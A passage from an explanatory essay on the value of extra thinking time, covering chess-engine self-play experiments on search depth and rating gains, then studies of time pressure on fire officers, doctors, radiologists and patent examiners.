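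If B is the branching factor and c is a constant that depends on the computer, the time needed to reach depth d is

t = c·B^d, so that d = log(t/c) / log(B)

Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of time. An engine with B = 5.5 that reaches 8 plies in three minutes needs 16.5 minutes for 9 plies, an hour and a half for 10 and more than eight hours for 11. Each extra ply takes log2(5.5), or about 2.46, doublings of time. If a ply adds 250 rating points, each doubling adds 250/2.46, or about 100 points.

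In an engine with a branching factor of 2, the same 250 points would be the gain from a single doubling of thinking time, because each extra ply takes one doubling. Most early experimenters reported points per ply, but engines of different periods need very different amounts of extra time to search one ply deeper.

### Belle and its successors

Heinz (2000) writes in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that the first attempts to relate playing strength to computing power date from 1978. James Gillogly, who had written a chess program at Carnegie Mellon University, drew a "technology curve" of playing strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale. Monroe Newborn compared the number of positions that different programs searched in three minutes, the usual time for a tournament move, with their tournament results. Such a comparison, like yearly ratings of the best chess computer,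 mixes the effect of speed with that of better programming.

Ken Thompson removed this difficulty in 1982 by matching copies of his machine Belle, then the world computer champion, against each other. The copies in each match differed by exactly one ply, from 3 plies against 4 up to 7 against 8. An extra ply added 246 rating points on average, with no sign that the gain shrank at greater depths. The next year he and Joe Condon played all the versions from 4 to 9 plies against one another. The average gain was 217 points a ply, perhaps a little less beyond 6 plies.

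Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs over the following fifteen years. An asterisk in the table marks a gain per doubling that was calculated from the gain per ply, assuming a branching factor of 5.5. For the other two programs, the experimenters varied time or speed directly.

| Year | Program | Games in all | Games per match | Gain per ply | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
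| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 20 | 246 | 100* |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 20 | 217 | 88* |
| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | – | 156 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 1,056 with Lotech | 16 | 195 | 79* |
| 1990 | Lotech | 1,056 with Hitech | 16 | 232 | 94* |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 50 | – | 109 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 120 | 20 | 228 | 93* |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | 80 | 200 | 81* |

TechMate ran on two Atari home computers. Its programmers, Szabo and Szabo (1988), fitted a curve to TechMate's games and Belle's, and concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines become more powerful. Later experiments showed they were right, but TechMate had played most of its games at short thinking times, and Heinz considers the games at long times too few to support the conclusion.

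Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon tested whether chess knowledge changes how much a program gains from deeper search. They built Lotech by removing much of the knowledge from their machine Hitech, then played six versions of each, searching 4 to 9 plies deep, against all the others. Lotech gained more from each extra ply than Hitech did. This makes sense if search partly makes up for missing knowledge, though with only 16 games per match the difference could easily be luck.

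Peter Mysliwietz varied the number of processors his program Zugzwang used, making each version about twice as fast as the one before. Over nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, the gain averaged 109 points per doubling and did not appear to fall. This measures parallel computing power more than serial time, but Zugzwang's processors worked together on one search, as Stockfish's threads do.

By the 1990s, researchers had found diminishing returns in checkers and Othello, and almost everyone expected them in chess. Yet Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, reported that a program searching one ply deeper than its copy scored roughly 80% at every depth anyone had tried. They argued that returns were diminishing in chess too, but that the effect was hidden because programs made so many mistakes at depths up to 9 plies that the deeper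 copy always found something to exploit, and because games between copies were unusually long.

A made-up example shows how long games can hide diminishing returns. Suppose the copy that searches one ply deeper finds a decisive improvement on 5% of its moves in a shallow match but on only 2.5% in a deep one, and that one such move wins the game. Over 90 moves, it finds at least one in 99% of the shallow games and 90% of the deep ones, so the results hardly change even though the benefit of the extra ply has halved. Over 20 moves, the figures are 64% and 40%, and the decline is obvious. Junghanns and colleagues therefore looked at who stood better after 10, 20 or 50 moves, as well as at final results. Heinz agreed that diminishing returns probably existed but did not think this analysis would survive a rigorous statistical test.

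### Thompson's forecast and Deep Blue

Thompson forecast from his results that a machine would play at world-class level once it searched 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched eight, and he later said its rating was probably 2300. If each further ply had added 200 points or more, two or three would have taken Belle past Kasparov's tournament rating of 2750. A forecast of four or five more plies is consistent with a gain of about 90 to 110 points per ply, half of what Belle had gained per ply in games against itself.

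An extra ply would probably gain less against other opponents than in self-play. Two copies of a program share the same knowledge and blind spots, so the deeper one finds nearly everything the other finds and searches one ply further. A human grandmaster makes different mistakes, which an extra ply may not expose. How far self-play exaggerates differences in strength was still an open question when Heinz wrote.

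In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, estimates that a three-minute search examined every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the depths reached during the match against the logarithm of the time taken. Deep Blue's depth, fifteen years after the first Belle experiment, was almost exactly what Thompson had forecast.

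The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Deep Blue differed from Belle in more than speed. Its designers gave up about two plies of uniform depth to follow forcing lines much further, and its 480 chess chips could detect some 8,000 features of a position. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 while searching 50 to 100 million positions a second. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million, at most two and a half times as many, which adds only about half a ply at a branching factor of 5.5. After the 1996 defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year improving the evaluation function. More depth can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between the two matches. Six games are also too few to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

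Deep Blue's speed illustrates how much faster a machine had to be to search slightly deeper. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, searched about 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was 180 times as fast, a gain of seven and a half doublings, but at a branching factor of 5.5 that adds only three plies.

### How often a deeper search changes the move

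Playing thousands of games between slow programs took more computing time than most researchers had. In 1985 Newborn proposed a cheaper method. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies and noted how often each extra ply led it to prefer a different move. If a deeper search changes the move less often, he reasoned, it should also add less strength. As a formula, his hypothesis reads

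RI(d+1) = RI(d) × BC(d+1) / BC(d)

RI(d+1) is the rating improvement from searching d+1 plies instead of d, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which the search to depth d chose a different move from the search one ply shallower. If BC falls from 20% to 18% and the previous ply added 200 rating points, the next one should add 180. Newborn's counts agreed closely with Thompson's match results.

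Hyatt and Newborn (1997) then had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. Crafty still changed its move about 15% to 17% of the time at the deepest levels, and they concluded that faster computers would keep making programs significantly stronger. Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, and got much the same result. He also removed four duplicate positions and recounted Crafty's changes from the original result file, because the published numbers did not match that file, as he explains in *Experimental Results*. His counts for opening, middlegame and later positions, combined, give these rates for the full set of 343.

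| Depth in plies | Crafty, moves changed | DarkThought, moves changed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| 12 | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| 14 | 15.5% | 13.7% |

The rates clearly fall between 4 and 12 plies, but 343 positions are too few to show whether they level off after that. A rate of 16% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points in a sample of that size, so a real fall from 17% to 14% could easily go unnoticed.

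In 2005 Jan Steenhuisen extended the work by having Crafty search the earlier positions to 20 plies and another 4,500 opening positions to 18. The chance that Crafty changed its move fell exponentially with depth, by about the same fraction at each ply, and it fell faster in positions near the end of the game. How fast it fell also depended on which set of positions he used, so earlier researchers may have disagreed partly because they used different test positions.

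Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, therefore grouped positions by their final evaluation. They took more than 40,000 positions from world championship games and had Crafty and the much stronger Rybka search each one to 12 plies.

| Program and type of position | Moves changed at 3 plies | At 7 plies | At 12 plies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crafty, White level or up to one pawn ahead | 36.0% | 30.5% | 23.2% |
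| Crafty, White at least two pawns ahead | 37.4% | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, White level or up to one pawn ahead | 28.6% | 24.0% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, White at least two pawns ahead | 22.4% | 16.3% | 12.2% |

The samples are large enough to put the fall beyond doubt. Extra depth changed the move more often when neither side was clearly ahead. The stronger program, Rybka, changed its move less often at every depth, which Guid and Bratko attribute to a better evaluation function. Sadikov and Bratko had earlier studied endgames with few pieces, where a program can search almost without limit, and had also found that programs with more knowledge reach diminishing returns sooner. In the journal version of their article, Guid and Bratko added a third program, Shredder, and came to the same conclusions.

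Among balanced positions, the stage of the game mattered less. Crafty changed its move at 12 plies in 25% of those before move 20 and 19% of those after move 50. The number of pieces made little difference except when few remained.

### Why a changed move may be worth little

Heinz objected to Newborn's hypothesis because a program can keep switching between a few equally good moves without playing any better. He proposed counting only changes to "fresh" moves, which the program had not chosen at any shallower depth. In his experiment, these made up 30% to 50% of all changes at every depth. In Guid and Bratko's balanced positions, the fresh share of Crafty's changes fell from 75% at 4 plies to 32% at 12, while another third were returns to the move it had chosen two plies earlier.

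One position from the 1961 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal contains both kinds of change. Guid, Pérez and Bratko, in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?*, list the move Crafty preferred for Tal at each depth. Its choice from 2 to 7 plies was to capture on d5 with the bishop. It switched to a rook move at 8 plies, back to the capture at 9, to a different rook move at 10 and back to the capture at 11. At 12 plies it chose the knight move that Tal had played in the game, which he went on to win. Newborn's method counts five changes, three of them fresh and two of them returns to the capture.

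Even a fresh move may be no better than the old one, or only slightly better. The method counts all changes equally, although a change that saves a rook decides the game and one that improves a good move by 0.05 pawns rarely matters. When one side is winning easily, either move may win. The deeper search can also be wrong, because its evaluations at the end of each line are estimates. Junghanns and colleagues addressed part of the problem by counting large and small changes in evaluation separately.

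Given these objections, strength could stop growing well before the moves stop changing. Match results from Fritz, a commercial program that Heinz tested in 2000, are consistent with this. Between 7 and 12 plies, the rate of changed moves in balanced positions fell by 24% for Crafty and 21% for Rybka. By Newborn's formula, the gain in strength per ply should have fallen by the same amount, but Fritz's gain halved over those depths. The comparison mixes three programs, but the gap is large enough to make counting changed moves a poor substitute for playing games.

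### Why twenty games were too few

The matches had a problem of their own, which Mysliwietz pointed out in 1994 and Heinz worked out in detail. Suppose the deeper copy scores 15 points from 20 games, or 75%. If one treats each point as an independent win or loss, the standard error of a score w from n games is

s = √(w(1 − w)/n)

For w = 0.75 and n = 20, the standard error is √(0.1875/20), or about 0.097. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true expected score could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. The extra ply could therefore add anywhere from 42 to 477 Elo points.

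To detect diminishing returns, a researcher must also compare two such matches, and the error of the difference is larger than the error of either score. With 20 games in each match, the error of the difference is √(0.097² + 0.097²), or about 0.137, so the two scores would have to differ by about 27 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment would probably miss a drop in a program's score from 80% to 60%, which corresponds to its advantage falling from 241 rating points to 70.

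The number of games needed to detect a difference rises with the inverse square of that difference. In later matches, Fritz's score against a copy searching one ply less fell by about 11 percentage points between 7 and 12 plies. An observed difference of that size is statistically significant only if each match has about 150 games. The average fall from one ply to the next was only about 2 points, which requires more than 4,000 games per match. These figures are somewhat too high because they treat each draw as half a win and half a loss, but matches of 16 or 20 games would be too short even after any correction.

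Heinz therefore concluded that none of the self-play experiments from 1982 to 1997 had measured the gain per ply with any confidence. Their average gains were more reliable than their trends, because an average pools all the matches. Belle clearly gained a great deal from each extra ply, but there was almost no evidence that it gained as much from the eighth ply as from the fourth.

### Fritz plays 17,150 games

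Heinz spent several months in 1999 and 2000 running Fritz 6 against itself on a handful of personal computers. Fritz was among the best programs on the market, and at his request its makers added a way to set different depths for the two sides. He turned off its ability to learn and had it play each randomly chosen opening twice, with colours reversed. To check that the openings were fair, he ran 2,500 games between two identical copies at 8 plies, in which White scored 51.4%. The seven matches between neighbouring depths added 14,650 games, for a total of 17,150.

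"Depth" here meant the number of rounds of iterative deepening. Within each round, Fritz could still search some lines deeper and cut others off early, as in a normal game.

Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. Guy Haworth analysed the enlarged data in *Self-Play* (2003), and the table gives those results beside the gains Heinz first published. The last column applies the Elo formula to the decisive games alone.

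| Depths | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Gain per ply, first published | Gain per ply, 3,000 games | Gain without draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 118 | 134 | 254 |
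| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 112 | 115 | 250 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 101 | 92 | 202 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 84 | 193 |

The twelfth ply added half as much as the seventh. From his original data, Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that the gains in the four deepest matches were smaller than those in the two shallowest, but he could not show that the gain fell at every step. The games averaged 63 to 68 moves at all depths, so game length can't explain the result.

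Haworth showed that Heinz had been too cautious. Heinz had drawn a confidence interval around each score and required that the intervals not overlap. Two equally wide intervals separate only when the scores differ by 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference needs about 2.8. Haworth also allowed for draws. If w is the expected score and D the share of draws, the variance of a single game is

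w(1 − w) − D/4

In the match between 12 and 11 plies, this lowers the standard error by about a third. With both corrections and the extra games, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the gain fell from the sixth ply to the eighth, tenth and twelfth, and from the seventh to the ninth and eleventh. Some neighbouring depths were still hard to separate, even with 3,000 games in each match. Haworth was 89.5% confident that the twelfth ply added less than the eleventh, but only 68% confident that the ninth added less than the eighth. The seventh ply may really have added more than the sixth, and Haworth suggested more tests at shallow depths to check.

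Draws account for part of the decline, because they compress the rating scale. The deeper copy's share of losses stayed near 11%, while many of its wins turned into draws. With draws excluded, the gain from an extra ply falls by 36% between the seventh ply and the twelfth, instead of 50%. Fritz did gain less from each extra ply, but the ratings overstate the decline.

Some programmers disputed that such a result shows diminishing returns. An argument recorded in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* holds that the gain from 5 to 6 plies should be compared with the gain from 10 to 12, because both are 20% increases in depth. By that measure Fritz shows no decline, since going from 5 to 6 plies added 159 points and going from 10 to 12 added 176. But going from 5 to 6 multiplies the search time by the branching factor, while going from 10 to 12 multiplies it by the branching factor squared. A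 ply is the better unit for deciding whether more time is worthwhile, since each ply takes about the same number of doublings of time.

### Houdini and the changing value of a ply

In 2013, Diogo Ferreira set out to match search depths to Elo ratings to find out how deep a grandmaster thinks. The experiment used Houdini, one of the strongest engines of its day, and found that one more ply was worth about 66 points on average. Haworth had also asked whether the decline was peculiar to Fritz, but that can't be determined from this single average.

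Most of the drop from Belle's 246 points per ply to 66 comes from a change in what a ply involves, rather than a decline in the value of search. Later engines discard unpromising lines early, so each ply takes much less time but is also less thorough. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine ProDeo, estimated its branching factor at about 2, meaning that one more ply took about twice as long. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, Hyatt estimated that an extra ply in such engines added around 50 points, often for less than a doubling of time.

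If Houdini's branching factor was also about 2, it gained about 66 points per doubling, compared with about 100 for Belle. Over thirty years, the gain per doubling had fallen by only a third, while the gain per ply had fallen by nearly three quarters. Converting plies into time is too uncertain to rely on the exact figures per doubling. Later tests of Houdini 3 and Stockfish avoided this conversion by doubling the thinking time directly.

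## 1980s to 2026: time pressure in medicine and other expert work

Outside chess, researchers have asked professionals how they made urgent decisions, hurried them in experiments, or followed workers whose employer allowed them less and less time per case. The measured losses in decision quality vary widely. Hurrying lowered medical residents' accuracy by half a percentage point in one experiment and by 18 points in another, a difference partly explained by the different ways the experiments hurried them.

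### Acting on the first workable option

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein began studying people who have hardly any time to choose. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about the hardest incidents they could remember. (Klein and Calderwood also worked on the study of hurried chess masters.) The three researchers expected to hear about difficult choices between options, but the officers rarely described any. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the researchers recall officers saying they had never made any decisions and simply followed procedures.

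The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. In 127 of them the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works. Officers compared options in only 18 and had to invent a course of action in the other 11. They made 122 of the decisions, or 78%, in less than a minute.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The situation brings a typical response to mind, and the expert imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the expert acts on it without looking for anything better. If the expert sees a flaw, they adjust the response, and consider another only if the adjustment fails.

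Recognition can also help experts notice that they have misread a situation. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was also getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and his colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together.

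Officers deliberated more when they lacked experience. A fire at an oil pumping station lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. Officers compared options in 8 of the 22 decisions there, versus 10 of 134 elsewhere. All nine decisions that took more than five minutes were made at that fire.

Klein and colleagues studied how the officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and some turned out to be mistakes. The interviews also can't show what an officer would have done with ten more minutes, because the fire would have spread in the meantime. When delay is that harmful, taking the first workable option makes sense even if more thought would produce a better one.

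### When quick judgment can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of intuition, spent several years with Klein trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experts can develop trustworthy intuition only if their surroundings contain reliable signs of what is happening or will happen next, and if they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

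Chess meets both conditions, and so does some medical work. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the task being impossible. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

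Experts can't rely on their confidence to judge whether an intuition is sound, because wrong intuitions may feel just as convincing. Many are also skilled at only part of their work. For example, an auditor may judge ordinary accounts well but be poor at spotting fraud.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest where extra time should add little, though they did not measure its value. An expert who has learned reliable signs will often be right at once, and thinking longer won't produce reliable signs where there are none. Time should help most when the available information contains the answer but working it out takes effort.

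Having more time helps only if people use it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students tested at leading American universities said the ball costs 10 cents, though a few seconds of checking would have shown that it costs 5.

### Random error and built-in error

Experts make some errors at random, so they might answer correctly if they saw the same case again. Other errors come from something they have learned wrong. A doctor who has learned to associate a set of symptoms with the wrong disease will repeatedly misdiagnose patients who have those symptoms.

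In an experiment published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg separated built-in errors from random ones. He had 29 clinicians use personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated how the clinician usually weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula kept its clinician's built-in errors but applied the same weights every time, so random error must have made the clinicians' judgments considerably less accurate.

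The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how more time reduces random error. It treats a choice between two answers as a running total of evidence. Each moment adds a little evidence, which points towards the right answer on average but varies at random. If the person must answer at time t, the chance of being right is

P(t) = Φ(v√t / s)

Here v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, s is the amount of random variation, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Evidence grows in proportion to t but random variation only in proportion to √t, so the right answer gradually becomes easier to identify.

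In the table, v/s is 0.5 and t is in minutes. The third column is for cases where the expert's knowledge is wrong, so the evidence seems to point to the wrong answer. The last column is for a mix of cases in which one in ten is like this.

| Minutes | Correct when knowledge is sound | Correct when knowledge misleads | Correct overall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 65.3% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 70.8% |
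| 4 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 83.7% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 88.2% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 89.8% |

With sound knowledge, the first minute raises accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 69%. The second minute adds 7 points, but between 8 and 16 minutes each extra minute adds only 0.7 points. Each doubling of time adds 7 or 8 points at first, but that gain eventually shrinks too because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

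When the expert's knowledge is misleading, more time makes the answers worse, because careful thought almost always leads to the wrong answer, and a hurried expert is sometimes right by luck. Overall accuracy therefore levels off near 90% as thinking time increases.

In the model, thinking never changes what the expert knows, so built-in errors look more permanent than they are. The officer in the burning house, for example, noticed that his understanding was wrong and abandoned it. Psychologists also mostly apply the model to simple choices that take about a second, so it is only a rough guide to a diagnosis that takes two minutes.

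### Why slow diagnoses are often wrong

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) found in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* that quick diagnoses were much more likely to be correct. They had 75 recent Canadian medical graduates each read and diagnose 25 written cases at their own pace. The correlation between time taken and accuracy was −0.54. Many psychologists and doctors used to blame diagnostic errors on fast, intuitive thinking. If they were right, slow diagnoses should have been more accurate.

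This doesn't mean that thinking longer made anyone less accurate. Like the world chess champions whose slow moves came in harder positions, the graduates chose for themselves when to stop. The drift-diffusion model covers this situation with a threshold, a, the amount of evidence a person wants before answering. Accuracy P and average time T are then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

T = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

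In this example, s = 1, and evidence builds up four times as fast in an easy case (v = 1) as in a hard one (v = 0.25).

| | Easy case, minutes | Easy case, correct | Hard case, minutes | Hard case, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hasty doctor, a = 1 | 0.8 | 88% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Careful doctor, a = 2 | 1.9 | 98% | 3.7 | 73% |

The careful doctor takes longer on both cases than the hasty one and gets more of each right. But both doctors are slower and less accurate on the hard case, so anyone who recorded only one doctor's times and answers might conclude that slow thinking causes mistakes.

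Quick diagnoses were also more accurate within 23 of the 25 individual cases, so differences between the cases can't be the whole explanation. Sherbino and colleagues also adjusted for the graduates' licensing exam scores. But the same case can be easier for someone who has seen the disease before than for an equally able colleague who hasn't. In 19 of the cases, graduates with more experience of that diagnosis were more accurate.

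Knowledge makes people faster and more accurate. *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns Following a Clinical Reasoning and Decision‐Making Task* reports an experiment in which specialists in digestive diseases diagnosed 77% of cases correctly and took 5.5 seconds on average, while second-year medical students diagnosed 62% correctly and took 8.2 seconds. The specialists would probably have done no worse if they had taken as long as the students.

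Doctors also slow down when something seems wrong. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, residents (doctors in specialist training) saw a suggested diagnosis with each case and took longer when it was wrong. Their own correct and incorrect diagnoses took about equally long, so even the link between speed and accuracy doesn't appear in every study.

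### Experiments that hurry doctors

To learn how time affects diagnosis, researchers have to control it. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues had residents diagnose 20 written cases on a computer. They told the group tested in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the group tested in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. They did not assign residents to the groups at random, but both groups had just taken the same national exam.

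ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) put more pressure on participants. They randomly divided senior residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups and had both groups diagnose eight written cases. After every case, they told one group that it was behind schedule.

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) studied five radiologists, who each reported on 12 abdominal and pelvic scans of varying difficulty at normal speed and 12 others faster (*Radiology Monthly's Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting Speeds*).

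| Experiment | People | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 204 residents | 44.5% correct, 69 seconds a case | 45.0% correct, 89 seconds a case |
| ALQahtani and colleagues | 42 residents | accuracy score 0.33, 96 seconds a case | accuracy score 0.51, 152 seconds a case |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues | 5 radiologists | major misses in 16 of 60 scans | major misses in 6 of 60 scans |

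Norman and colleagues concluded that encouraging doctors to slow down does not make them more accurate. That is a fair conclusion about the instruction, but the group told to be careful spent only 29% longer on each case, or about a third of a doubling. With 204 people and 20 cases each, chance could have hidden a true benefit of about 3.5 percentage points. At that rate, a full doubling would add nearly 10 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from more time.

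The Saudi residents lost 18 points when they had about two thirds of a doubling less time. That loss seems too steep to come from lack of time alone. With only 42 residents, the true loss could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points, and repeated messages about falling behind may have distracted or worried them. An engine has no such reaction when a tester halves its time. In a later analysis, time pressure seemed to matter only for doctors with intermediate experience and cases that were not too difficult. This would make sense if experts already knew the answers and nobody could work out the hardest cases, but 42 people are too few to split into subgroups with much confidence.

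The radiologists' results point in the same direction, with four of the five missing more at the faster speed. Time may matter more for reading a scan than for a written case that fits on one screen, because a radiologist has to look through many images and can't recognise a tumour in a part they skipped. With 60 scans at each speed, the increase in major misses could be as small as 3 percentage points or as large as 30.

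Other experiments have not found clear harm. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning*, a review, contrasts the Saudi result with two studies that did not find the same effect. In one, 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors worked under either fast or slow conditions, and experience clearly affected accuracy. In a newer experiment, described in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, time pressure made emergency physicians faster but did not significantly change how often they thought of a blood clot in the lung, the diagnosis the researchers had in mind. With only about 40 physicians and a p-value of 0.09, the result is inconclusive.

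Another way to measure the value of thinking is to compare people's first answers with their final ones, as Moxley did with chess players. *Blink or think can further reflection improve initial diagnostic impressions* used computer records of 500 residents who took an American certification exam in 2010. The residents changed 12% of their answers to diagnosis questions, or about 10 out of 80. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong, so the net gain was at most about 3 questions, or 4 percentage points. This small gain excludes most of the value of thinking, because the residents had already taken as long as they wanted over their first answers.

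Researchers still disagree about what doctors should do. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, favour building doctors' knowledge over telling them to slow down. Norman co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of the earlier experiments. *Deciding about fast and slow decisions*, a commentary, objects that most medical decisions don't have to be made within seconds or minutes, and that speed alone doesn't distinguish intuition from analysis. Both positions are compatible with the numbers, since a doctor who doesn't know a disease gains little from another 20 seconds, while one who does may still miss it when rushed.

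### Patent examiners with half the time

The largest study of time limits in expert work covers real decisions by patent examiners, which take hours. Examiners search earlier publications to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to others in the field. The US Patent Office gives them less time for each application as they are promoted to higher pay grades. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain any change.

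The table gives the hours allowed in one of the least complex fields and one of the most complex. The last column shows how much the same examiner's grant rate had risen since grade 7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
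| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| 13, with some signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

By grade 14, examiners had about half as much time, and their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher. After adjusting for years of experience, Frakes and Wasserman estimated the increase at 10 points. When they analyzed hours instead of grades, doubling the time was associated with a grant rate 9 to 24 points lower.

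The law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, and finding a reason takes work, so examiners who run out of time fall back on granting. Examiners with less time made relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which often require piecing together several earlier publications. Hurrying therefore biases their decisions, whereas in the simple drift-diffusion model it only adds random mistakes in both directions.

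To test whether the higher grant rate reflected worse decisions, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved in both places than those granted by grade 7 examiners. Most of the grade 14 patents would probably have been granted at grade 7 too, so the additional ones must have been considerably weaker than the average difference suggests. However, foreign decisions are an imperfect standard, and nobody checked each American patent for validity.

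Promotion changes the time allowed, but it also raises pay, and at the top two levels it lets examiners approve some or all of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Within a grade, they usually fell over time despite pay rises, then jumped at the next promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners probably weren't just receiving better ones.

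These checks make lack of time the most likely explanation, though supervisors may have informally relaxed their scrutiny of promoted examiners. Frakes and Wasserman also know only how many hours the office allowed, not how many each examiner spent. Their figures therefore measure the effect of a tighter quota, which an employer controls, rather than exactly how much an hour of thought improves a decision.

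If every examiner had as much time as those at grade 7, the patent office would issue roughly 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. With the same budget, it would also process fewer applications and keep inventors waiting longer. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the pay for the extra hours, but they don't claim to have found the ideal number of hours.

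### Feedback, missing information and sources

Chess players learn the result of every game within hours, and an engine can show them where they went wrong. A doctor in an emergency department may never find out what happened to a patient, and few of the patents an examiner grants reach a court that could declare them invalid. Experts without such feedback can keep making the same errors for years, and extra time for each case won't reveal them. Without known outcomes, researchers also have much poorer measures of decision quality than game results.

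Unlike a chess player, who has all the information needed to choose a move, a doctor often can't make a diagnosis from the patient's symptoms alone. The doctor may need to ask another question, order a test or see whether the symptoms change. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for test results. The written cases in most experiments leave out this part of the work, so they resemble chess puzzles more than ordinary hospital work.

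Tournament players may not consult books or engines during a game, but doctors and patent examiners are expected to look things up. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* shows how much of the value of time can come from looking things up. Clinicians first answered 16 medical questions from memory, with no time limit, and got about a third right, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. They then answered again using a search engine for medical literature, under three levels of time pressure.

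| Time pressure during the search | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
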